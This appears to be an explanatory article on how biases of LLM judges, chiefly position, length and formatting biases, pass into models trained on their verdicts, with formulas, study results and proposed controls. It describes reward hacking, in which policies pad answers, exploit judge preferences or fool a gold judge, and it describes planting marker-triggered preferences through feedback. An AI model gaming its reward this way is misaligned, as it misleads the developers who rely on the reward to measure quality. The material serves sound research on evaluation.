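# Biased AI judges and the language models trained on their verdicts

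## How does a judge with a known bias work as an experiment?

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, predicting what comes next. Developers also use these models to grade text, by showing a model a question and another model's answer and asking for a verdict. A model used this way is called a judge, after the phrase "LLM-as-a-judge". In *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) explain that judges are appealing because expert graders are expensive and hard to find in large numbers, while older automatic metrics mostly count overlapping words and miss much of what makes a story or a set of instructions good.

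A judge's verdicts can also train a model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers adjust the model so that it more often writes the kind of answer people chose. Human comparisons are slow and costly to collect. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers increasingly have a judge make the comparisons instead. The judge's comparisons are called AI feedback, and the model being trained is called the policy.

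Researchers have documented many biases in AI judges. Ye and colleagues alone measured twelve types, as *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) notes, and *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) found that even strong judges remain susceptible to several. *Judging the Judges* (2026) takes it as given that policies inherit their judges' biases, and Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, write that these biases pass unnoticed into the models that judges help to train. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) is more careful, treating a divergence between what training rewards and what developers want as a possibility to measure rather than a necessary result of training harder.

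Once researchers have measured a judge's bias, they can test whether a language model trained on its verdicts picks it up. If the judge favours long answers, the model should start to write longer ones. The judge works like a treatment in a trial, and the researchers know in advance which effect to expect.

### From a verdict to a training signal

A judge's verdict may be a score, often from 1 to 10, or a yes/no answer to a question such as whether a solution is correct. The judge may also compare two answers and pick the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. For tasks with no single right answer, developers often write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), the judge marks each criterion true or false, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria marked true divided by the sum of all the positive weights.

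Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers by making each word in them more probable. Developers can use a judge to choose these examples by sampling several answers to each question and keeping only those the judge scores highest. If the judge favours long answers, the examples it selects are longer than average, and the model learns to imitate them.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Older RLHF first fitted a reward model, a separate network that predicts which answer a rater would choose, and then trained the policy to score well with it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip that network. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, DPO minimises

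−log σ( β [ log π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺) − log π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻) ] ),

where π is the probability that the policy gives to an answer, π₀ is the same probability before DPO began, σ is the logistic function, and β controls how far the policy may move from its starting point. Each update makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The formula contains only which answer won, so a win on merit and a win on length count the same.

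Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), is a form of reinforcement learning, in which the policy writes its own answers during training and learns from their rewards. GRPO samples a group of answers to one question, and the judge gives each answer a reward, which is either a score or 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. In *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, Gupta and Joshi point out that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including wrong answers.

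### What counts as a bias

Judge bias is the change in a judge's verdict when only a feature irrelevant to quality changes. Xu and colleagues formalize this using s(x), the score for a question and answer x, and T, an edit that preserves the answer's facts and logic. An unbiased judge satisfies E[s(T(x))] = E[s(x)], so its average score is the same before and after the edit, and any systematic gap is bias. They sampled 4,500 questions and made matched versions of the answers for seven kinds of bias. Some edits only add a label, such as a prefix that attributes the answer to GPT-4 or to the much older GPT-2, or a note that 92% of reviewers found it helpful. Others change the answer's text, as when a model inserts a few transitional phrases to make it slightly longer.

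Comparing the scores of long and short answers in an ordinary collection would be easier, but it can mislead because the long answers may also be better. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) give the example of a collection whose negative texts happen to have more typos. A reward model that reacts only to typos will then appear to penalize negativity. Having a language model rewrite each text with the opposite sentiment only partly solves this, because the rewriter tends to fix the typos too. They therefore rewrite twice, from negative to positive and back again, and compare the two rewrites. Both have been through the rewriter, so its side effects cancel, provided that they do not depend on the direction of the rewrite or interact with the feature under study. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) avoids rewriting. In its central control, the answers stay identical byte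 for byte and only the examples in the judge's prompt change, so any change of verdict must come from the judge.

People can disagree about whether a feature affects quality. Xu and colleagues had people rate the answers with rewritten prose and confirmed that their quality had not changed. Xia and colleagues define bias differently, as any gap between the judge's preferences and those of people. By their definition, a judge that favors padding exactly as much as people do has no bias, though comparing matched answers would show one. Matched answers work better for an experiment on training because they identify the feature to look for in the policy's writing.

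The link between bias and training is easiest to see in an equation that Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use as the basis of CHERRL, their environment for planting biases in a judge:

judge score = true quality + bias term + noise.

The bias term is what irrelevant features add to the score, and noise is random error. Reward hacking occurs when the average bias term rises during training, raising the policy's reward, while average true quality stays the same or falls.

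Suppose that a judge adds two points for padding, and that GRPO samples these four answers to one question:

| Answer | True quality | Bias term | Judge score | Score minus group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, plain | 6 | 0 | 6 | −0.5 |
| Good, padded | 6 | 2 | 8 | +1.5 |
| Weak, plain | 5 | 0 | 5 | −1.5 |
| Weak, padded | 5 | 2 | 7 | +0.5 |

Training makes the weak, padded answer more likely and the good, plain one less likely. If all four answers had been padded, subtracting the average would have cancelled the two-point bonus, and training would have favoured the better answers. A bias can therefore steer GRPO only where the policy's own answers differ in the feature. Similarly, in DPO, a bonus that both answers in a pair receive cannot decide which one wins.

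Random noise has a milder effect than bias. Suppose a pass/fail grader randomly accepts a share ρ⁺ of wrong answers and rejects a share ρ⁻ of right ones. Gupta and Joshi explain that the expected reward for a right answer then exceeds that for a wrong one by 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. With error rates of 10% and 20%, this gap shrinks to 0.7 of its full size, but right answers still receive more reward on average, and the studies in their survey mostly find that such errors slow learning. A bias depends on a feature that the policy can reproduce, so its effect accumulates. Zhang (2026) notes in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* that the automatic tests used to grade computer programs have a similar problem, because tests that accept a particular wrong program accept it every time and the error never averages out.

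### The experiment and its four checks

The experimenters first measure the judge's bias for or against a feature on matched answers, and use its sign to predict which way the policy should change. They then train the policy on the judge's verdicts and count the feature in the policy's own answers. The change in the count is the drift. If the experimenters put the bias into the feedback themselves, this is a planted-bias experiment.

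*Behavioral Canaries* (Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, 2026) used deliberately biased feedback to let an outsider detect whether a company had trained on private documents. The researchers placed a rare marker in some documents and arranged the feedback so that, when the marker was present, it favoured answers with a distinctive pattern, such as a short run of emoji. For each of two datasets, they trained 100 policies, half with the documents and half without. The pattern was too rare to count in generated text, so they measured how much the marker raised the pattern's probability on new documents. On the question-answering data, this identified 67% of the policies trained with the documents, while also wrongly flagging 10% of the others, although only 1% of the training examples carried the planted preference. Chen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning passed only a weakened form of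 the preference to the policy. Gupta and Joshi's remark about amplification suggests the opposite, and both can be right in different set-ups. A judge's measured bias can therefore help predict which way a policy will drift, but hardly how far it will drift.

Things other than the judge's bias can also change a policy, and four checks guard against them. Haosen Wang applied all four in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026). Wang used GRPO to train two small policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on school mathematics problems. The judges were reference-free, meaning that each received the problem and the proposed solution but no answer key, and had to decide whether the final answer was correct.

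The experiment first needs a baseline from before training. One of Wang's judges, with 3 billion parameters, accepted 27% of the smaller policy's wrong answers at the start and 86% late in training. Only the increase can be an effect of training. In Zhang's experiment, the baseline changed the interpretation. Wrong programs that passed the tests were as common in the first steps as later on, which suggests that the tests were rewarding errors the policy already made and that training had not taught it new ones.

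The second check is a comparison run that repeats the training with a judge that lacks the bias. This is necessary because training can change a policy even when the reward is meaningless. Gupta and Joshi recount a study in which random rewards raised a mathematics model's score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse, but *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports high accuracy in some random-reward runs that started from a half-trained model of one of those families. Wang's comparison runs used the answer key as the reward. The larger policy gained 5.4 percentage points with the answer key but made no clear gain with any judge, so the judges were the problem. The smaller policy made no detectable progress even with the answer key, so its failure to improve under a judge is not evidence against the judge.

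A gold measure is an independent standard of quality that isn't used to reward the policy. When Wang trained the smaller policy with the 3-billion-parameter judge, the judge's acceptance rate on test answers rose from 57% to 91%, but accuracy against the answer key, the gold measure, fell from 33% to 25%. Open-ended writing has no answer key, so researchers often use a stronger judge instead, which is a weaker safeguard. Gupta and Joshi describe one study in which the policy's answers came to fool the gold judge as well.

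Finally, the test prompts must not be used in training. Chen and colleagues split their documents into three non-overlapping sets, for the reward model, the policy and the final test. Wang kept back 200 problems for the test. Under the 3-billion-parameter judge, the accuracy of the smaller policy's sampled answers to the training problems rose from 24% to 39%, but its single most probable answers to the test problems were never more accurate than before training. Wang traced most of the rise to the policy's random samples moving closer to the answers that were most probable from the start. The test should therefore also draw answers in the same way before and after training.

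### Real and planted biases

Studying a bias that a real judge already has is realistic, but the bias's effects are hard to isolate. Wang and colleagues point out that real judges have many biases at once and that true quality is usually unobservable, so a change in the policy seldom has one clear source. *QUBRIC* (2026) kept the training data and the starting model fixed and changed only the judge. One judge, a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, rewarded longer answers, and the policy trained with it hit the output length limit more often, as one would predict. But the judges also differed in many other ways, and longer answers sometimes do contain more, so part of the lengthening could be a sensible response to the task. Replacing a faulty grader with a stricter one doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of a bias either. Zhang did this with two sets of program tests and kept everything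 else equal, yet on 313 of 378 tasks the two sets had no test in common.

An experimenter who plants a bias in a judge knows which feature earns a bonus and how large the bonus is, and can do a comparison run by leaving the bonus out. But the setup is artificial. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), which planted errors in the grader of a simple task, acknowledges that real graders can have several interacting faults, and that these may depend on the question as well as the answer. A planted bonus may also be larger than any real bias, or reward a feature that no real judge favors.

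Planted biases are most useful as positive controls, where the experimenter knows there is a bias to find. If a strong planted bias has no detectable effect on the policy, then finding no drift under a real judge means little, because the experiment might be unable to detect any. Instead of planting a bias, *BiasReducer* (2026) edits a real reward model to weaken its existing biases and trains the same policies once with the original model and once with the edited one. This allows a close comparison using a real bias, though the edit may change more than the bias.

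### Three explanations for a failure

Feedback training can go wrong for different reasons, which are hard to separate when the raters are human. If a policy becomes flattering, the raters may like flattery, or they may want accuracy and mistake agreeable answers for accurate ones. The reward model, which is trained to stand in for the raters, may also overrate some answers they would have rejected. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts common failures by cause in a similar way. It attributes flattery to preference data that reward agreement, and wordiness to a length bias in the reward model. It attributes cases where reward rises and human preference falls to over-optimisation.

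Over-optimisation has a characteristic course. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives the law that Gao and colleagues found for it:

gold reward = d₀ + d₁√KL − d₂·KL.

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and the d's are fitted constants. The positive term dominates early and the negative one later, so true quality peaks where √KL = d₁/(2d₂) and then declines, even as the reward model's score keeps rising. DPO shows the same pattern, although it has no separate reward model.

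Raters' preferences are no easier to establish. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often give ratings without holding an opinion, or make one up on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on whether an exchange was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

An AI judge is easier to test than human raters because it can grade as many matched pairs as the experimenter prepares. Its bias can be measured before training starts, and where its scores serve directly as the reward, there is no separate reward model to introduce biases of its own. If the policy then drifts in the measured direction and the comparison run does not, the drift comes from the judge's verdicts. If the policy instead gains reward through a feature on which the judge had shown no bias, over-optimisation is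 the more likely explanation, because training has led the policy to produce answers unlike those used to test the judge.

Researchers also need the gold measure to tell a judge's preferences from its mistakes. A judge meant to check correctness makes a mistake when it accepts an answer that is wrong according to the answer key. A bonus for emoji that researchers build into the judge is a preference, and a policy that learns to use emoji has responded to what the feedback rewarded. Open-ended writing has no answer key, so the distinction depends on what the developers meant the judge to reward, which a rubric may not make clear.

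## Can a policy exploit a judge that favours one position?

When a judge compares two answers, it may favour one because of where it appears in the prompt. This tendency is called position bias. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found a strong position bias in every judge it tested, and most of them favoured the first answer. This bias may not clearly affect a policy trained on the verdicts, because the policy writes only the text of its answer, and the training software sets the answer's position.

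### Measuring the bias

The usual test for position bias shows the judge the same pair of answers twice, in opposite orders. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) calls a change in the preferred answer a position flip. Lin Shi and colleagues ran the test on 15 judges in *Judging the Judges* (2024). On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chat questions, GPT-4 chose the same answer both times in 82% of pairs and Claude 3 Haiku in 57%. On software-development tasks, Claude 3 Haiku did so in only 23%.

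Flips alone do not prove that a judge prefers a slot, because a judge that chose at random would flip on half of all pairs. Shi and colleagues therefore also repeated some prompts without swapping anything, and found that capable judges mostly repeated their choice. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, isolate the effect of order by subtracting the share of verdicts that change on a plain repetition from the share that change after a swap.

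Another approach is to show every pair in both orders and count how often each slot wins. Without position bias, each slot would win half the time. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, did this for 21 judges on MT-Bench. These are some of their results:

| Judge | Distance from a 50% win rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.4 |
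| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 19.2 |

Qwen 3 8B was also the most repeatable of the judges tested for consistency, because it kept making the same choice based on position. Several models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2, ran with their built-in reasoning switched off and might do better with it on.

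Newer judges have less of this bias. Lukassen and colleagues tested five language models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that a swap changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, compared with 37 and 21 for two older OpenAI models. However, all eight typed decision models they tested had the bias. These cheap judges return a probability for each option without writing any text. A swap changed up to 24 in 100 of their verdicts, although the prompt told them to ignore the order.

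A judge with a small position bias on one task can have a large one on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 looks nearly fair in the table above, but *BayesJudge* (2026) had it compare pairs of news article summaries in both orders, and its verdict depended on the order for 908 pairs. It chose whichever summary came second both times in 794 of those pairs, and whichever came first both times in one.

The measured bias also depends on the test. Soumik's *Judging the Judges* put the same answer in both slots and found almost no position bias in five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, which has the second-largest bias in the table. This test is probably too easy, because a judge can declare identical answers a tie. The judges in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* always did so, despite their strong bias on answers that differed.

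### Close pairs

Shi and colleagues found that judges flip more often when the two answers are close in quality. Part of this pattern comes from how they measured closeness. They calculated a model's win rate from the judge's own verdicts, counting each flip as half a win, and took the win rate's distance from 50% as the quality gap. Frequent flips therefore pull the win rate towards 50% and can make the answers look closer in quality than they are.

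Other evidence supports the same conclusion without this problem. Norman and colleagues compared MT-Bench with JudgeBench, a harder set in which one answer is objectively correct. The median flip rate rose from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench, and Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 8% to 25%, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less on JudgeBench. When Lukassen and colleagues pooled most of their bias tests, the typed decision models reversed 30% of the verdicts they had given with less than 60% confidence, but only 3% of those given with more than 90%.

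*Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) points out that AI feedback typically compares answers from the same model. Such answers will often be close in quality, so training tends to use the judge on pairs where its preference for one position has the most influence.

### Why the slot gives the policy nothing to learn

Suppose that two answers are equally good and that the judge picks whichever stands first 70% of the time. That is about as lopsided as Qwen 3 8B. If the software orders the answers at random, each stands first half the time, and its chance of winning is

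½ × 0.7 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.5.

The judge's preference for one position still makes each label partly arbitrary, but across all the labels it doesn't favour either answer. An answer's text doesn't predict its position, so the preference acts as noise, and the policy can't exploit it by changing how it writes.

Position bias makes real differences in quality look smaller. Suppose a judge without the bias would pick the better answer 70% of the time, and that quality and slot add up on the log-odds scale. (The log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)), and DPO uses the same scale.) If the biased judge picks the better answer 84% of the time from the first slot and 50% from the second, that answer wins 67% of the time when the order is random. In this model, a stronger slot preference brings the two answers closer to a tie but never puts the worse one ahead under random order, so the policy should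 learn the same things more slowly.

Suppose a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 70% of the time, and a developer always puts each new sample before the older answer it is compared with. New samples that are only as good as the older answers will win 70% of the comparisons, and the training log will show an improvement that didn't happen.

The training algorithm determines whether the bias also changes the policy. In GRPO, the bias favours every sample in the group equally over the older answer, so most of its effect cancels. In DPO, the labels favour new answers over old ones, so training reinforces whatever distinguishes the new ones. If they happen to be slightly longer, the policy learns to write longer answers, even if the judge has no preference for length.

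Judges are sometimes shown answers in a fixed order. In its main comparisons, *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a study of leaderboards that rely on judges, always put the reference answer first and the candidate second. It acknowledges that a preference for one position would not average out and could shift the win rates. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), one specialised judge, a reward model, scored between 29.6 and 75.8 on an instruction-following test, depending on the order of the answers. The researchers randomised the order when they collected rewards for their own policy.

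### Judging both orders

Random order removes the direction of the bias but leaves the noise. To reduce the noise too, a developer can have the judge see every pair in both orders and average the results. Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, compare the policy's answer y with a fixed reference answer and use the reward

r(y) = ½ [ p₁(y) + p₂(y) ],

where p₁ and p₂ are the judge's probabilities that y is better when y stands first and second. If y is identical to the reference, its reward is exactly 0.5, whatever the slot preference. *HRLAIF* (2024) likewise averaged each answer's scores over both orders before training, and *ArenaRL* (2026) scores both orders when it trains agents.

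In the example with one better answer, averaging 84% and 50% gives 67%, the same as random order gives in the long run. The second call makes each label more reliable, but the average is still three points lower than it would be without the slot preference.

When a judge returns only a winner, the developer can keep the verdict if both orders agree and record a tie if they don't, as Soumik did in *Judging the Judges*. If two answers are equally good and the judge picks the first slot 70% of the time, independently on each call, the two verdicts conflict in 58% of cases. Standard DPO cannot use ties, so the training data excludes those pairs. Excluding them loses little when the answers really are equal, but the developer has paid for two calls without getting a label.

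Judging each pair in both orders doubles the computation and helps little when the judge has little position bias. For the typed decision models of Lukassen and colleagues, it changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 percentage points. Among Soumik's five judges, using both orders by itself clearly helped only Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose agreement with human raters rose by 4.7 points.

Some options require fewer calls to the judge. *Pinned and Still Unstable* suggests swapping the order of the answers in only a handful of near-ties to check whether a problem exists. *Will the Judge Flip?* investigates whether a simple classifier can predict a flip from the judge's internal activity during a single call, which would let a developer make the second call only for doubtful pairs. Developers can also train the bias out of the judge. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) used example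 verdicts from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to start training a judge of creative writing. Claude gave the first answer the higher score about 60% of the time, although every pair appeared in both orders. The researchers kept only the pairs that Claude had judged correctly in both orders.

*J1* (2025) compared judges trained on both orders of each answer pair with judges that score one answer at a time, which have no slots to prefer. The single-answer judges did better when a pairwise verdict counted as correct only if it was right in both orders. But single-answer judges can have a position bias too, because they choose from a list of scores. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, rotated a five-point scale so that every score appeared equally often in every position. An unbiased judge would have chosen each position 20% of the time. When rating summaries, Gemma-3-27B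 chose the last position 31% of the time and the first only 12%, while GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first. Reordering the scale changed which answer scored highest on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the data. The policy controls neither the order of the scale nor the slot its answer appears in. But the bias still matters when developers train only on the top answer. Averaging over a few random orders of the scale reduces it.

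### When the slot depends on the answer

A slot preference can turn into a preference about content if certain answers tend to get certain slots. Let p be the chance that the judge picks the first of two equally good answers. Let q be the share of pairs in which the answer with some feature, such as bullet points, stands first. That answer then wins with probability

½ + (2q − 1)(p − ½).

With p = 0.7 and q = 0.8, the answer with bullet points wins 62% of the time, and a policy trained on these labels would learn to use bullet points. If either p or q is ½, the effect disappears. A developer who can't fix the judge can therefore still solve the problem by randomising the order.

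It is easy to introduce such patterns into data by accident. Soumik's first set of pairs for testing a preference for formatting always had the formatted answer in slot A, and he later added mirrored pairs to separate the effect of formatting from that of position. Similarly, if the software always lists one model's answers first, a judge that favours the first slot will appear to favour that model, and a policy trained on its verdicts will move towards that model's style.

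Test data can also put the better answers in one slot, which makes a judge that favours that slot look accurate. The CALM benchmark, a collection of tests for judge bias, always showed the better answer first, and RewardBench, a common test of reward models, had all its correct answers in slot A. A judge that always chose the first slot would get a perfect score on such data, and a developer might then use it to train a policy. Lukassen and colleagues and Norman and colleagues both shuffled the answers before using these datasets. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) warns of the same problem with judges that compare images, and tests each judge in both the original and the reversed order.

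Sometimes the judge favours a label rather than a position. *Your LLM Judge may be biased* describes an experiment in which the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 classified excerpts from film reviews as "(A) Negative" or "(B) Positive". It got every positive excerpt right, but only 15% of the negative ones. A bias towards positive words could explain this, so the researchers changed the options to "(A) Positive" and "(B) Negative". The model then leaned towards "Negative", which suggested a bias towards the last option. But when the researchers listed (B) first, the model still favoured it. When they relabelled the options "(P)" and "(N)", accuracy was 75% on positive excerpts and 96% on negative ones.

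*Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) gave models up to 160 options and found that their choices moved towards the start of the list as it grew. Numbering the options in reverse made little difference, so the main cause in that study was the order of the options rather than their labels.

Swapping the order of two answers also balances a judge's preference for one label, provided that the labels stay with the slots. Swapping doesn't help with a judge that grades one answer at a time as "(A) wrong" or "(B) correct". If that judge prefers (B), it will accept too many wrong answers, and the developer has to vary or replace the labels. The policy can't choose the label either, but it will receive reward for mistakes that the judge would have caught with a better prompt.

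### Position bias as a negative control

No published experiment appears to have trained a policy on feedback with a known position bias and then measured how its answers changed. *HRLAIF* and *ArenaRL* averaged the judge's feedback over both orders before using it for training, so they don't show how an uncorrected judge would have affected the policy. The prediction that random order prevents drift therefore rests on the arithmetic above.

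Position bias under random order can serve as a negative control, because researchers can measure a strong bias in the judge and still expect the policy's answers not to drift in any particular direction. They could train one policy with a strongly position-biased judge and random order, and a second on the same judge's verdicts averaged over both orders. The first policy should learn more slowly, but its answers should not become longer, more formatted or otherwise different in style from those of the second. If they did, position bias would be an unlikely cause, and the researchers should look for a fault in the experiment. As a positive control, they could train a third policy on pairs where answers containing a harmless marker appear in the judge's favoured position 80% of the time. That policy should start using the marker.

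Random ordering works as a control only if the judge's slot preference is equally strong for all kinds of answer. Shi and colleagues found that answer length was weakly but detectably related to which slot a judge favoured. If a judge favours the first slot more strongly when it holds a long answer, long answers win more than half of their comparisons even in random order. The judge then also has a length bias, which the policy can exploit by writing longer answers.

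## Do policies become longer and more formatted when the judge prefers that?

Training can change how long a policy's answers are and how many headings, bullet points and bold words they contain, but not their slot in the prompt. A judge's preference for length or formatting could therefore change how the policy writes. This effect is hard to test because long answers often contain more useful information, and the training algorithms can lengthen answers even when the judge has no preference about length.

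### Separating length from information

Early tests of verbosity bias padded answers artificially and checked whether judges then preferred them. In 2023, *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* set out to compare judges' preferences with those of people instead. The researchers first sampled 100 answers from one model to each of three writing prompts and had GPT-4 compare them. When the gap in length was large, GPT-4 almost always chose the longer answer. But the longer answers may have been better, so they turned to a public collection of conversations on which people had already voted. They defined verbosity bias as

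P(judge disagrees with people | people chose the shorter answer) − P(judge disagrees with people | people chose the longer answer).

GPT-4 scored 0.328 and the older GPT-3.5 scored 0.428, so both disagreed with people much more often when people had chosen the shorter answer.

This metric treats every human vote as correct, which can make an unbiased judge look biased. Suppose that the longer answer is better in 70% of pairs, and that people pick the worse answer 20% of the time, whatever its length. A perfect judge of quality would disagree only with the mistaken votes, which make up 37% of the votes for shorter answers and 10% of the votes for longer ones. It would score 0.27, the difference between the two, without any bias. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 score higher than that, but voters' mistakes may account for part of their scores.

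To explain why judges prefer long answers, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, split an answer's quality into two parts. Desirability covers properties that don't depend on length, such as correctness and consistency. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which they estimated with conditional entropy and which usually grows with length. They then varied each part separately, with GPT-4 as both writer and judge. Answers repeated three times in a row, which were longer but contained no extra information, won fewer than half of their comparisons with ordinary answers. Detailed answers won more often than ordinary ones, and concise answers less often. GPT-4 therefore seemed to respond more to information than to word count. But it could still reward information that nobody needed. When asked whether a tweet was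 offensive, one model wrote more than 500 words, and GPT-4 preferred this to a shorter answer that people liked better.

Another approach is to correct for length after the judge has given its verdicts. On AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions, a judge compares each model's answers with those of GPT-4, and the model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. Dubois and colleagues introduced the length-controlled win rate, which Hu and colleagues describe. It fits a regression to the verdicts, with length as one of the predictors, and then removes the length term to estimate how often the model would win if length made no difference. Hu and colleagues compared both versions with human votes on three sets of answers by GPT-4. For the third set, the prompt asked for answers that were relevant and logical as well as detailed:

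| Answers | Human votes | Judge's win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the length correction is unreliable because it moves the results away from human preferences. But people's votes may also depend on length, and if they do, a measure that removes the effect of length should disagree with them. Hu and colleagues' alternative, AdapAlpaca, compares each answer with a reference answer of similar length. In that test, the concise answers won 30% of the human votes instead of 11%, so the length of the competing answer did affect people's votes. The judge's win rates also came within about one percentage point of the human ones.

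### Judges with different preferences

Different judges have different biases. In *Justice or Prejudice*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) catalogued twelve and tested six judges for them, mostly by editing the answers or the judge's instructions and counting how many verdicts stayed the same. A policy could learn to exploit four of them by writing longer answers, citing invented sources, adopting an emotional tone, or reaching the right result through faulty reasoning. Five others involve influences outside the answer's text: its position, the name of the model that supposedly wrote it, a claim that most people preferred it, the author's supposed identity, or an irrelevant remark about the author. The remaining three concern whether the judge reasoned before deciding, whether it wrote the answer itself, and whether it was told that someone had revised the answer.

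Padding an answer left 88% to 98% of the verdicts unchanged, depending on the judge, while adding emotion left 65% to 80% unchanged. These figures don't show the direction of the bias. Ye and colleagues found that some judges disliked very long answers and others favoured them, and these preferences would have opposite effects on a policy.

Soumik's *Judging the Judges*, published in April 2026, measured the direction. For 50 questions, a model wrote a short answer and an expanded version that was meant to add no new facts. The expanded versions were almost three times as long on average. For another 50 pairs, the same content appeared once in plain prose and once in markdown, a simple markup for headings, lists and bold text. Each judge's score is the share of pairs in which it preferred the longer or formatted answer, minus the share in which it preferred the other one:

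| Judge | Preference for length | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Soumik also cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length. The five judges each chose the better, full version in 88% to 100% of pairs, so those that favoured padding could still identify a more complete answer.

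Claude Sonnet 4's preference for concision is weak evidence of a bias, because a margin of six pairs out of 50 could be chance. The preference also disappeared under other prompts. Claude's score became +0.06 when Soumik asked it to reason step by step, and +0.14 with a prompt that added a scoring rubric and showed the answers in both orders. The same changes moved GPT-4o from −0.04 to +0.26 and +0.28, respectively. Researchers who want to predict a policy's drift should therefore measure the judge's bias with exactly the prompt they'll use in training. The pairs were also flawed, because in 16 of the 50 the supposedly expanded answer was shorter than the original.

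The preference for markdown was larger, but it may not all be bias. Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown every time for mathematics and factual questions, where a clear layout may help the reader, and showed no preference in creative writing. Soumik and a volunteer each judged 30 pairs and chose markdown 57% of the time, compared with 73% to 97% for the four judges that favoured it and 53% for GPT-4o. But the two people agreed on only 53% of the pairs, and with 60 votes the margin of error is about 13 percentage points. This suggests that some judges favour markdown more than people do, but not precisely how much more.

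Other studies also found differences between judges. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions on which researchers had voted. They used a regression to separate the effect of length from the effects of citations and of content found in only one of the two answers. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 30B strongly favoured longer answers, while Skywork-Critic-70B, a model trained specifically to judge, hardly did. The researchers' own votes showed no significant preference for length.

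The result can also depend on how researchers choose the answers to test. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, had six judges, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, score single answers from 1 to 10. Most gave padded answers slightly lower scores than the originals. GPT-4o's average, for example, fell from 9.12 to 8.78. But the researchers had chosen the originals for their high GPT-4o scores, so padding could not raise the scores much.

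Formatting bias also extends beyond headings and lists. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) compared answers with copies that had one formatting feature removed. The older GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text in about 90% of pairs, and the versions with emojis or links in 87% each.

Researchers could use these differences by training copies of one policy on the same prompts, each with a different judge from Soumik's comparison. Every judge would get his original prompt. With Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, the policy's answers should become longer and somewhat more formatted. With Claude Sonnet 4, they should become more formatted but not longer, and with GPT-4o, they should change little in either respect. Any lengthening caused by the training algorithm should appear in all three runs. No one appears to have published this comparison. *QUBRIC* came close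 by changing only the judge, but its judges also differed in other ways.

### Does training on AI feedback lengthen answers?

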